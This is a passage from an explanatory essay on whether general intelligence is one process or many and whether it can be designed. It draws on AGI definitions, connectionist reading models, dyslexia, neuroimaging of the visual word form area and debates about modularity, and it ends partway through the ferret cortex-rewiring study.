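# Is general intelligence made of many specialised processes, and can it be designed rather than copied from the brain?

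## What does it mean for intelligence to be composed, designed or copied?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example, and computer scientists have hoped since the 1950s to build a machine with the same ability, called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have long disagreed about whether a single process could produce most of general intelligence or whether it takes many specialised processes, each doing little besides one kind of mental work, such as turning letters into sounds. They have also disagreed about whether engineers could design a general intelligence, or find one with an automatic search, without copying a biological brain.

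Ordinary intelligent behaviour, such as cooking from a recipe, draws on many abilities. The cook recognises letters, turns them into words, uses grammar to work out what goes into what, and remembers the quantities while looking away from the page. She finds the onions, controls a knife and smells whether the garlic is burning. She also has to schedule all this. Doherty, Barker and colleagues (2015), in *The cooking task*, list planning, multitasking and prospective memory (remembering to do something at a later moment) among the abilities that a meal demands. In the computerised task of *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury*, participants have to get eggs (5.5 minutes), coffee (4), sausages (3.5), pancakes (3) and toast (2) ready at the same time while also laying a virtual table. The right plan is to start the eggs first, the coffee 90 seconds later, and the toast three and a half minutes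 after the eggs.

Some of these abilities can fail while others survive. Doherty and colleagues describe a study by Fortin's team in which people with head injuries matched healthy controls on standard psychological tests but were worse at cooking a meal. Fortin's team attributed this to problems with planning and prospective memory. The evidence is mixed, since Chevignard's group found that one standardised test did predict patients' errors in the kitchen.

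Listing the functions a task demands does not identify the mechanisms that perform them. *A Novel Ecological Approach Reveals Early Executive Function Impairments in Huntington's Disease* matches each measure from a simulated kitchen to functions such as planning, task switching and divided attention, with the caveat that these are "difficult to disentangle". Watching someone cook does not show whether planning when to make the toast and remembering to make it depend on two mechanisms or on the same one.

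### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "general intelligence". Many AI researchers use it to mean breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide that range into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, movement or other output), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each faculty and comparing it with a representative sample of adults. The faculties describe what a system achieves, and the framework deliberately leaves open how, so a system could do well on all ten with one process or many. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also defines general intelligence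 by breadth, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and rejects the idea that it is a unified capacity.

Psychologists who study mental tests usually use "general intelligence" to mean the g factor. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is a statistical summary of these positive correlations. It accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in test scores, according to *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018). The g factor describes differences among people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no g factor, although each person could still read, cook and keep accounts. A correlation between abilities also doesn't show that they share a mechanism. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares this to physical strength.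 People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because age, hormones and exercise affect many muscles at once, even though the arms and legs have different muscles.

The AI researcher François Chollet uses a third meaning, measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By that measure, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after a weekend. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides existing definitions of AGI into those that require a system to be able to do the tasks already and those that require it to be able to learn them. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the definitions based on learning, partly because these have an obvious measure,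 which is how quickly a system adapts to something new.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks that mattered in human evolution. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history but whom a modern chess program beats easily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* contains a similar argument that human limits are a matter of quantity, since pen and paper can extend a limited working memory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible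 problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it does with the resources it has.

### One process, many processes, or a process that builds others

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which its writer described as exploratory and not confident, sets out two hypotheses about how general intelligence works. It treats a mind as an optimiser, a process that searches for good solutions. The compact hypothesis is that a single optimiser can handle most real-world problems efficiently without being a collection of narrow ones.

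The word "efficiently" matters because random guessing will eventually solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking entries in random order takes about half a million checks on average. Opening the list in the middle and discarding the wrong half each time takes at most twenty. Only an efficient method would count as general intelligence in the essay's sense.

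A short definition also doesn't make something "compact" in the essay's sense. A few lines of mathematics can define AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. But the essay does not call AIXI compact, because those lines range over an infinite collection of separate programs.

The ensemble hypothesis holds that any single process is either far too slow or too limited in what it can do, so general ability comes from selecting, generating and combining many narrow processes. These processes need not match problems one to one. For example, a process for judging quantities might serve both cooking and carpentry, and cooking also draws on many other processes.

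The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what they imply about transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by learning another. If general intelligence is compact, a forecaster who gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting prices, since both draw on one underlying skill. If it is an ensemble, she may have to learn about prices almost from scratch. The essay concludes that effort spent on making a mind smarter would bring much greater benefits in the compact case, and that AI would advance faster. This conclusion is weaker than it may look, because the essay relies partly on unpublished work and on a model in which accurate predictions earn money through something like betting, which it acknowledges does not cover every case. The compact hypothesis also has several versions. One holds that the single process is efficient for every kind of real-world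 problem, while a much weaker one holds that it is efficient only for common or important problems.

A reader of the essay replied that a mind might work in one of three ways. It might apply one process to every task without any internal adaptation. It might need specialised processes but be able to build new ones as tasks come along, which makes it "universally adaptable". Or it might have a fixed set of specialised processes and little ability to go beyond them. *Book Review*, an essay on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes this last kind of AI as a range of separate services. The service that runs presidential campaigns cannot design a rocket, just as a car, a crane and a gun are different machines.

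The essay's writer answered that "ensemble" had mostly meant the universally adaptable kind, since there are too many possible problems for a fixed set to be practical. They still disagreed about transfer. The reader pointed out that improving the machinery that builds specialised processes should help with many tasks, and that even a mind with a single process would pick up knowledge of limited use, since learning particular chess positions does not help anyone play Go. The writer replied that better building machinery mostly means learning the next subject sooner, not becoming more accurate in every subject already learned. Each seems right about a different sort of improvement. A cook who gets better at learning from recipes will pick up Thai food faster without getting better at the pastry she already makes.

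For a universally adaptable system, "one or many?" has no single answer. A single mechanism may build many specialised processes, whose number grows as the system learns. An infant and an adult could therefore have the same building machinery but different numbers of processes. There is also no sharp line between a fixed set of processes and an adaptable one. The reader called the difference "a spectrum" and placed humans somewhere along it, able to learn much that no ancestor did, but not everything. A commenter on an earlier post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, similarly guessed that the nearest thing to general intelligence in humans may be a "skill acquisition module" that produces specialised modules, and that its reach may depend on whether a new subject fits one of the brain's native ways of thinking.

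Engineers have also proposed systems that mix general and specialised processes. Serpico and Frixione describe NARS, an architecture by the AI researcher Pei Wang. Its general component does the reasoning and learning, and can also run programs for particular subjects. It is more useful to ask how much of the work the general component does, and how far improving it helps with everything else, than to ask whether NARS is one process or many.

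### Four ways to obtain an intelligent system

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow. A recipe that includes the step "season to taste" falls short, because the cook has to judge how much seasoning to add. The four main ways to obtain an algorithm that behaves intelligently differ greatly in how much of the work they leave to human designers.

The most direct way to design intelligence is to write the program by hand. This is design in the strictest sense, because the programmer chooses each step and can usually say what it is for. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried this in the 1950s with their General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problems. Serpico and Frixione note that such early attempts, despite some success, led only to systems for narrow domains.

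Most current AI systems instead come from training. A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. In training by gradient descent, a computer measures the error in the network's output, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

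A network with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it answers any input *x* with *w* × *x*, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network answers 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes as *w* rises, is −16, so increasing *w* slightly reduces the error. Raising *w* by one-twentieth of the gradient's size takes it to 1.8. The answer is then 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3, although nobody programmed the network to multiply by three.

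A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, that learns from a huge amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then typically train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They design the layout of the network, choose the training material and decide what counts as an error. But training sets the parameter values, and the developers may not know what mechanisms have formed among them.

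This is one reason developers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private, because a model's correct answers are weak evidence of ability if they appeared in its training data. They also recommend tasks that each isolate one faculty, since a single total can hide uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives OpenAI's language models GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scores of 27 and 57 percent, on a scale that takes a well-educated adult as the standard. The models did well in areas that depend on knowledge but very poorly at storing long-term memories.

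Algorithm search automatically generates candidate algorithms, tests them and keeps the better ones. Gradient descent is also a search in a loose sense, but it adjusts the numbers within a single structure. Algorithm search can compare candidates with quite different structures, using only a score for each. The designers decide which candidates are possible and what the test rewards, and the search can find a working mechanism that none of them thought of. Their choices matter a great deal because no search method is best for every possible problem (the no free lunch theorem). Biological evolution is the obvious precedent, and Serpico and Frixione mention some researchers who want to imitate its course and others who want to give a machine the learning abilities of a human infant.

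The remaining route is whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies the structure of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Engineers would design the scanner and the simulation software, but the organisation of the mind would come from evolution and one individual's life. Despite its name, whole brain emulation is a simulation in Serpico and Frixione's terms, because they use "emulate" for matching human behaviour by any means and "simulate" for matching the underlying mechanisms as well.

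Designers can also borrow from the brain without copying all of it, and researchers disagree about how much to borrow. According to Serpico and Frixione, Stan Franklin and colleagues accept that an AGI could work without a biologically inspired architecture, but think it sensible to follow biological minds because these are the only working examples. Wang answers that computers and humans differ in many fundamental ways, so designers should have a reason for each feature they copy.

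How much there is to design depends on how many parts a mind has. A general intelligence would be easiest to write by hand if it were compact. If it were universally adaptable, a programmer would have to write the machinery that builds specialised processes and could leave the rest to learning. If it were a fixed set of specialised processes, she would have to write all of them from the start. Someone copying a brain could in principle succeed without knowing how many processes it contains, as long as the copy included them all.

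## What does a mind do when it reads?

Reading is a good test of whether a mind can build a specialised process that evolution did not supply. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact* (Pegado, 2022) dates the first writing systems to about 5,000 years ago, and literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Children pick up speech without formal teaching, but they generally need lessons to learn to read.

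### From print to meaning

Suppose the cook's recipe says "chop the mint". As she reads, her eyes jump three to five times a second, pointing the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest, at each part of the line in turn. She has to recognise each letter whatever its size or typeface. Reading uses an older primate ability to recognise objects at different distances and angles. But monkeys and human infants also treat mirror images as the same object, which helps with recognising a cup from either side but makes it harder to tell "b" from "d". Pegado reports that children can keep confusing such letters for two or three years after they start to read.

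The cook also has to register the order of the letters, since "salt" and "slat" contain the same ones. Skilled readers have little trouble even when letters are swapped, as in "pitcure". Beginners take longer to read longer words, but skilled readers read short and long words at about the same speed, which suggests that they process all the letters of a word at once.

She can then turn the spelling into sound. A phoneme is a unit of speech sound, and a grapheme is the letter or group of letters that spells it. "Mint" has four graphemes, while "chop" has three, because "ch" spells a single sound. She can also recognise "mint" as a whole word she has seen before. Either way, she arrives at a word that can mean a herb or a factory for coins, and she uses the rest of the sentence to work out which. Finally, she uses grammar to work out that "the mint" is the thing to chop.

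These steps overlap in time. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) describes recordings from electrodes inside the brain, in which a region sensitive to words responded to parts of words within 250 milliseconds and distinguished similarly spelled whole words only after that. The later activity may depend on feedback from other regions. A list of steps does not show how many mechanisms perform them. Psychologists have debated the number of mechanisms most thoroughly for reading aloud, where they can compare a regular word like "mint", an irregular word like "yacht" and an invented word like "rint".

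### Two models of reading aloud

The dual-route model holds that people have two ways of turning print into sound. In *DRC* (2001), Max Coltheart and colleagues described a computer program that implements the model. In the program, letters activate both routes. The lexical route finds the whole word in a mental dictionary and retrieves its pronunciation. The non-lexical route uses rules to convert each grapheme into a phoneme, from left to right.

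For "mint", both routes give the same pronunciation. For "yacht", the dictionary gives the right pronunciation while the rules give something like "ya-ch-t". According to *Neural correlates reveal sub-lexical orthography and phonology during reading aloud*, this conflict explains why people take longer to pronounce irregular words. "Rint" has no dictionary entry, so only the rules can provide a pronunciation. Coltheart and colleagues report that many factors affect the program's response times in the same way as people's. But the program has no working route through meaning, so it can pronounce "yacht" without representing anything about boats.

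The triangle model, which Seidenberg and McClelland introduced in 1989, is a neural network with three connected groups of units, for spelling, sound and meaning. It has no dictionary or list of rules. Each word is a pattern of activity across many units, and the patterns for other words use the same units. Learning "hint" therefore makes "mint" easier to pronounce, while learning "pint" makes it slightly harder. This fits the finding that people read a word faster when similarly spelled words sound like it. The same connections can produce a pronunciation for a made-up word like "rint". Learning other words helps little with "yacht", so pronouncing it depends more on connections through meaning.

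The 1989 network read real words well but was poor at invented ones. Coltheart and other critics concluded that no single system could read both irregular and invented words. Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995), in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, blamed how the network represented letters. It coded each letter together with its neighbours, so what it learned about the "l" in "log" did not carry over to "glad" or "split". Their new network had separate groups of units for a syllable's opening consonants, its vowel and its closing consonants. It had 108 input units for graphemes, 100 intermediate units and 57 output units for phonemes.

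Plaut and colleagues trained two copies of this network on about 3,000 one-syllable words. The copies pronounced an average of 99.9 percent of those words correctly. The researchers then tested the networks on invented words and compared how often people and networks gave the pronunciation that standard spelling rules predict.

| Regular pronunciations (percent) | Based on regular words, such as "hean" | Based on irregular words, such as "heaf" | A separate set, such as "frane" |
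|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| 1989 network | 60.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| 1995 networks | 94.2 | 69.8 | 88.8 |

The new networks' lowest score was partly due to strict scoring rules. Under those rules, "grook" should rhyme with "spook", but nearly every English word ending in "ook" rhymes with "book". When Plaut and colleagues also accepted pronunciations that matched a similar real word, the networks scored 97.7 percent and people scored 95.9 percent.

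The experiment shows that a task can include rules and exceptions without needing a separate mechanism for each. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of the 1989 network, which found that it had not divided itself into two such parts during training. The networks can only pronounce short English words, so they are not compact general intelligences. Much of their success also came from human design, because the researchers had to find a way of representing words that let what a network learned about one word transfer to others.

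The two sides have since moved closer together. According to *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies*, the three leading models all assume that knowledge of particular words is separate from general knowledge of how spelling relates to sound. The third of these, the Connectionist Dual Process model, keeps the dictionary but replaces the fixed rules with a trained network. *NDRA* proposes a rival model with a single route, but credits this hybrid with the best simulation results of any earlier model.

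### Why decoding and comprehension multiply

Someone can pronounce every word in a sentence without understanding it. In 1986 the psychologists Philip Gough and William Tunmer proposed a formula for how the two abilities combine, known as the Simple View of Reading:

R = D × C

Here R is reading comprehension, D is decoding (turning print into words), and C is language comprehension, the ability to understand the same material when hearing it. Each ranges from 0 (no ability) to 1 (perfect ability).

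A child with a decoding score of 0.9 and a comprehension score of 0.5 has a reading score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. She can read most of the words in a passage, but would struggle to understand it even if someone read it to her. Another child has a decoding score of 0.1 and a comprehension score of 0.9. He would easily understand the passage if he heard it, but his reading score is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Averaging the two scores instead would give him 0.5 and make him look like a middling reader.

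Because the reading score is the product of the two abilities, weakness in either one limits it. The second child's score can't rise above 0.1 unless his decoding improves, even if his comprehension becomes perfect. Improving his comprehension by 0.1 would add only 0.01 to his score, while the same improvement in decoding would add 0.09, doubling the score. For the first child, improving comprehension by 0.1 would add 0.09, and the same improvement in decoding would add 0.05.

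A small weakness in decoding can also hold a reader back. Pegado describes randomised trials in which first graders practised telling mirror-image letters apart and then napped to help them remember. The combination doubled their reading speed.

People use the same ability to understand language whether they are reading or listening. A child who learns to read mostly learns to connect print to abilities she already has. An adult who learns only the spelling rules of Italian, and none of the language, can read an Italian newspaper aloud without understanding it.

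### What brain damage reveals

Some brain injuries damage reading while sparing closely related skills. In 1892, the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described Monsieur C., who could still write but could no longer read after damage to a region towards the back of the brain that deals with visual recognition (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*).

Decoding can break down in two opposite ways. People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but have difficulty with invented ones like "rint". People with surface dyslexia can read "rint" but pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, turning "sew" into "sue". The existence of both patterns, which psychologists call a double dissociation, makes it unlikely that people with phonological dyslexia have trouble with invented words simply because those words are harder and any damage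 would affect them first.

Both models can explain the two patterns. In the dual-route model, phonological dyslexia comes from damage to the rules and surface dyslexia from damage to the dictionary. In the triangle model, phonological dyslexia comes from damage to the connections between spelling and sound, and surface dyslexia from losing the support of meaning. When the 1996 team damaged a network that linked only spelling and sound, it reproduced surface dyslexia only to a limited extent. They reproduced it better with a network that had learned to pronounce words with support from meaning and so relied on that support. The patients are therefore evidence against a single undivided pathway, but they don't show whether one of the pathways contains a dictionary.

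Inferring the parts of a healthy mind from damaged ones is also risky, because the brain reorganises after an injury and a patient's errors may reflect the recovery as well as the damage. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph investigated this by damaging a replica of the 1996 model and then retraining it. Ghuman and colleagues point out that the same problem can be linked to different places in the brain depending on whether patients had strokes, surgery or degenerative diseases. Some patients keep relatively normal language after losing regions that seem critical for it.

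The problems often extend beyond reading. Ghuman and colleagues report that people with surface dyslexia tend to have difficulty naming objects, and those with phonological dyslexia tend to have difficulty lip-reading. This makes sense if reading relies on older processes. An object's name, like the pronunciation of "yacht", has to be learned as a whole, whereas lip movements, like letters, correspond systematically to sounds. A patient who seems to have lost a part of reading may have lost a process for speech or naming that reading also uses.

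Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence. Before operating on some patients with epilepsy, surgeons use it to disrupt a small region of the brain temporarily and see what fails. Stimulating the visual word form area, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds more to words than to other images, disrupts reading but not the naming of objects or faces. At other sites nearby, stimulation disrupts both reading and naming, or object naming alone. Researchers still disagree about whether the visual word form area represents words in particular or does a more general job that reading depends on heavily.

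### Do words displace faces?

The visual word form area is in roughly the same place in readers of every writing system, which is surprising because it did not evolve for reading. To explain this, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis, which holds that learning to read takes over brain circuits that evolved for related purposes, such as recognising faces and objects. If reading takes space from these older functions, the brain's responses to faces or objects should shrink as its response to words grows.

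In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) tested this by following ten French six-year-olds as they learned to read. The researchers scanned each child about every two months from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, and eight returned for a seventh scan a year later. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In the scanner, the children looked at words, numbers, objects, faces, bodies and houses, and pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared, which kept them attentive without requiring them to read.

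At the start, none of the children could read more than seven words a minute. By the end of the first school year they averaged 33, and a year later 59. The first two scans showed no special response to words. Such a response appeared two to four months after school began, already where it usually is in adults, and eight of the ten children eventually had a clear visual word form area. The other two had weaker signs of one.

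Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues had scanned the same children repeatedly, so they could find the region in the last scans and check what it had responded to in earlier ones. It had responded weakly to objects and hardly at all to faces, and it still responded to objects after it began responding to words. The areas that responded most to faces, bodies, houses or other objects did not shrink or move. The response to words had developed in tissue that was not strongly specialised for anything else.

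As children read faster, their right hemisphere responded more strongly to faces. Earlier research had found that the left hemisphere responded slightly less to faces in literate adults than in illiterate adults, but only in tissue some distance from the centre of the face area. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore revised the recycling hypothesis. They suggest that words don't take over tissue already used for faces, but occupy uncommitted tissue into which the face area would otherwise have expanded, so faces take up more room on the right instead.

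Ten children are a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly for their ability to keep still. The scanner averaged activity over cubes of tissue three millimetres wide, so a single cube could contain both neurons for words and neurons for objects. The children also got older as they learned to read. Their response to words tracked reading speed even after the researchers allowed for age, but without a comparison group the study can't fully separate the effects of reading from those of everything else that happens in the first year of school.

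*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 48 preschoolers, aged about five, to one of two summer camps. Both camps gave 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, with the same schedule and teachers. One taught letters, their sounds and how to blend them into short words. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening, without any print. Before and after the camps, the researchers measured the children's responses to faces, cars and invented words using magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

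Children at the letter camp learned more letters and got better at pronouncing invented three-letter words, while children at the other camp did not. In the region where the visual word form area usually develops, the response to words relative to cars changed differently in the two groups, but the response to words relative to faces did not. In the letter group, changes in the response to words and changes in the response to faces had a positive correlation of 0.48. If words were displacing faces, the children whose response to words grew most should have lost the most response to faces. When Yeatman and colleagues added 16 more children who had taken the letter course, they found a clear increase in the response to words and stable responses to everything else.

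In the trial, the children who had studied spoken language responded less to words afterwards, which no theory had predicted, and this drop accounted for much of the difference between the camps. The letter group did not yet respond more to words than to other images. Magnetoencephalography blurs neighbouring regions together. A child who was more alert at the second session might also have responded more strongly to every kind of picture, which would produce a positive correlation between responses to words and faces even if the two were not linked.

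Together, the two studies are good evidence that children do not lose existing face responses when they begin to read, but they are less informative about competition over several years. Yeatman and colleagues cite a longer study of schoolchildren in which some cortex that had responded to limbs came to respond to words. They also cite a study of patients who had lost visual cortex in the right hemisphere, in whom words and faces seemed to compete for space in the left. The strong version of recycling, in which words displace faces from the start, looks wrong, but a weaker version, in which words compete for room to grow and sometimes take territory from other categories, could still be right.

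### How new is the new process?

Ghuman and colleagues argue that word recognition consistently settles in the same place mainly because of the brain's wiring, rather than by simply taking over the face area. Scans of children who cannot yet read show that the future visual word form area already has stronger connections to language regions than the neighbouring face area does. It also receives detailed information from the centre of the visual field. Ghuman and colleagues suggest that these connections evolved for naming things and for combining the sight and sound of speech, although researchers have yet to show directly that reading and lip-reading share a pathway in the same people.

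Beginners do not seem to acquire the whole reading system at once. In *Learning and retrieving holistic and componential visual-verbal associations*, Quinn, Taylor and Davis (2017) taught adults an invented alphabet and the names of invented objects over two days. The adults could work out unfamiliar words from their letters, but knowing one object's name did not help them name another. Reading the new script produced more activity in regions associated with processing a word part by part. In the 20 adults in the main analysis, brain activity did not differ between practised and unpractised words, so there was no sign yet that they had stored whole words. The French children's scans also suggest that readers change their method with practice, since areas associated with effortful, letter-by-letter reading became active in the first months of school and then became less active.

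Reading therefore shows that a human brain can build a specialised process for a task our distant ancestors never faced, as a universally adaptable system would. It does not show that the brain starts out blank or that people learn all their specialised processes. Before they started school, the children in the French study already had brain areas that responded most strongly to faces or to houses, and existing connections seem to have limited where an area for words could develop.

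Children also get a lot of help from teachers, who give them a working script and show them how to use it. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues suggest that scripts changed over the centuries to suit the visual system, moving from pictures towards abstract shapes that are less likely to be confused with objects or faces. If so, earlier generations have already done most of the search for a system that children can learn.

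In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture passes on ways of thinking as well as facts and skills. Reading is her clearest example of a "cognitive gadget", a mental mechanism that people acquire from others instead of inheriting genetically. She extends the argument to imitation, understanding other people's minds, and language. In her view, genes provide a fairly modest starting kit, including more sociable temperaments, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general-purpose learning, and people develop cognitive gadgets from it through social experience.

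Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist who studies culture, replied in 2019 that instincts versus gadgets is a false choice. He thinks most human mental skills depend on both evolved dispositions and cultural input, and that a cultural skill often works by recruiting and adjusting an evolved one. The evidence on reading fits this description well, because reading uses existing machinery for vision, speech and naming. Heyes can accept this and still argue that culture makes the result a reading system. The disagreement is harder to settle for language and imitation than for reading. Historians know roughly when writing began, and researchers can compare people who read with people who never learned. Nobody can date the first speech nearly as well, and almost everyone grows up surrounded by it.

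## Is the brain one learning system or many specialised ones?

Children develop the process that recognises written words when they learn to read, using brain tissue that evolved for other purposes. The abilities to recognise faces, understand speech and solve problems are much older, and scientists disagree about how the brain acquires them. Some think evolution supplied many mechanisms, each shaped for its own job. Others think the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is mostly one kind of learning tissue, and that its regions do different jobs because they receive different inputs.

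### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known case for many specialised mechanisms in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that he attributed to mental modules, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and a characteristic way of breaking down. Fodor did not require a module to have all nine, but he considered one of them, informational encapsulation, more or less essential. An encapsulated system can use only its input and its own store of information, not information held elsewhere in the mind.

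The usual example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Encapsulation also helps explain why perception is fast, since a system with less information to consult can finish sooner.

Fodor applied this account to perception and language but not to reasoning. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant. A cook who smells smoke may think of the toast, her neighbour's barbecue or a news report about a forest fire. An encapsulated system could not make those connections, so Fodor concluded that general reasoning is not modular. He also doubted that scientists would ever explain general reasoning, partly because he did not expect it to have a distinct location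 in the brain.

Even perception may be less encapsulated than Fodor thought. When experimenters replace the first sound of a word with a cough, people who hear "the *eel is on the axle" report hearing "wheel", while those who hear "the *eel is on the orange" report hearing "peel". The meaning of the sentence seems to affect what they hear. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. This suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system, though it doesn't show that an adult's beliefs can change what she sees.

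Evolutionary psychologists went further than Fodor and argued for massive modularity, the hypothesis that modules also do reasoning and planning. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that specialised mechanisms would be faster and more reliable than general ones at solving the problems human ancestors repeatedly faced, such as finding food and mates. The philosopher Richard Samuels replied that a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. Another philosopher, Peter Carruthers, argued that a complex mind could evolve only if natural selection could change one part without disturbing the rest. But many traits do not evolve separately. For example, the number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the left and right sides of the body match, and brain areas may also be unable to change size independently.

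Massive modularity also needs a weaker definition of a module. Carruthers gave up encapsulation in Fodor's sense, and Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* (2006) defines modules by functional specialisation alone. By that definition, the brain's reading area is a module even though nobody is born with it, so finding many such modules would not show that each of them evolved for its function.

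### Faces and language

Some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia, while their other mental abilities remain normal. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* also mentions a very rare opposite condition, in which people can recognise faces but not objects. As with the two kinds of dyslexia, this double dissociation suggests that the brain uses at least partly separate mechanisms to recognise faces and objects.

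The damage does not show how those mechanisms became separate. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher identified the fusiform face area, a brain region that specialises in faces, but Isabel Gauthier's team found that it also responds to cars and birds in people who are experts on them. Six-month-old infants can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay treats this narrowing as evidence against a general process for perception, but we would also expect it if a general learning process were adapting to the faces that babies usually see.

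There is more evidence about language. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a connected set of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to speech, writing and sign language. Their exact location varies from person to person, so they first have to be found in each participant, usually by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while she reads lists of made-up words. Researchers can then measure how the same areas respond to other tasks.

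The brain's language areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else the researchers tested. They show little or no response when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. People whose brain damage is mostly confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still do mathematics and reason. Evidence from these patients is important because an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. For example, language areas respond somewhat when healthy people judge the meaning of pictures, but people with severe aphasia (loss of language through brain damage) can perform that task normally.

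The language network handles only part of understanding language. It responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a coherent story, so other networks must keep track of the plot. Fedorenko and colleagues also found no area within it that deals only with grammar or only with word meanings. The divisions linguists make within language do not seem to match divisions in the brain.

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) object that the method is circular because it picks out areas that respond to language and then tests whether they respond to language. They also argue that averaging hides activity in other areas, and that different grammatical forms produce patterns spread across the whole brain. In their view, the supposed language areas may be hubs that coordinate many other regions.

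The charge of circularity is easier to answer than the objection about averaging, because Fedorenko and colleagues find the areas with one part of the data and measure their responses with another. Cory Shain and Fedorenko have also identified the network without a language task, from the way activity rises and falls while people rest or listen to music, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*. An average can still hide brief or scattered activity. But patients can lose language and keep reasoning, or the reverse, which should not be possible if both depended on the same machinery.

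### One circuit, repeated

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one small circuit, a column of neurons running through its depth, repeated many times. On this hypothesis, a column in the visual cortex and a column in the auditory cortex are nearly identical, and what each does depends on its connections. In *The Generalist Brain Module*, Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025) describe such columns as generalists that can become specialists through experience.

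Mountcastle's proposal would explain how a brain could acquire so many abilities without a separate design for each. But neuroscientists dispute how similar the columns are, and Horton and Adams argued in 2005 that the column has no specific function as an anatomical unit. The proposal also covers only the cortex, so deeper brain structures could still be specialised from the start. Even if all columns looked alike under a microscope, they might learn differently. Researchers can test this by giving a region input it does not normally receive and observing what it does.

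In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to brain tissue that normally processes sound. They removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex, and nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into it. They did not alter the connections between the thalamus and the cortex.

The auditory cortex normally contains a map of sound frequency, in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar frequencies. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the rewired cortex contained a map of the retina instead. This is a considerable change, because frequency varies along only one dimension while the retina has two.

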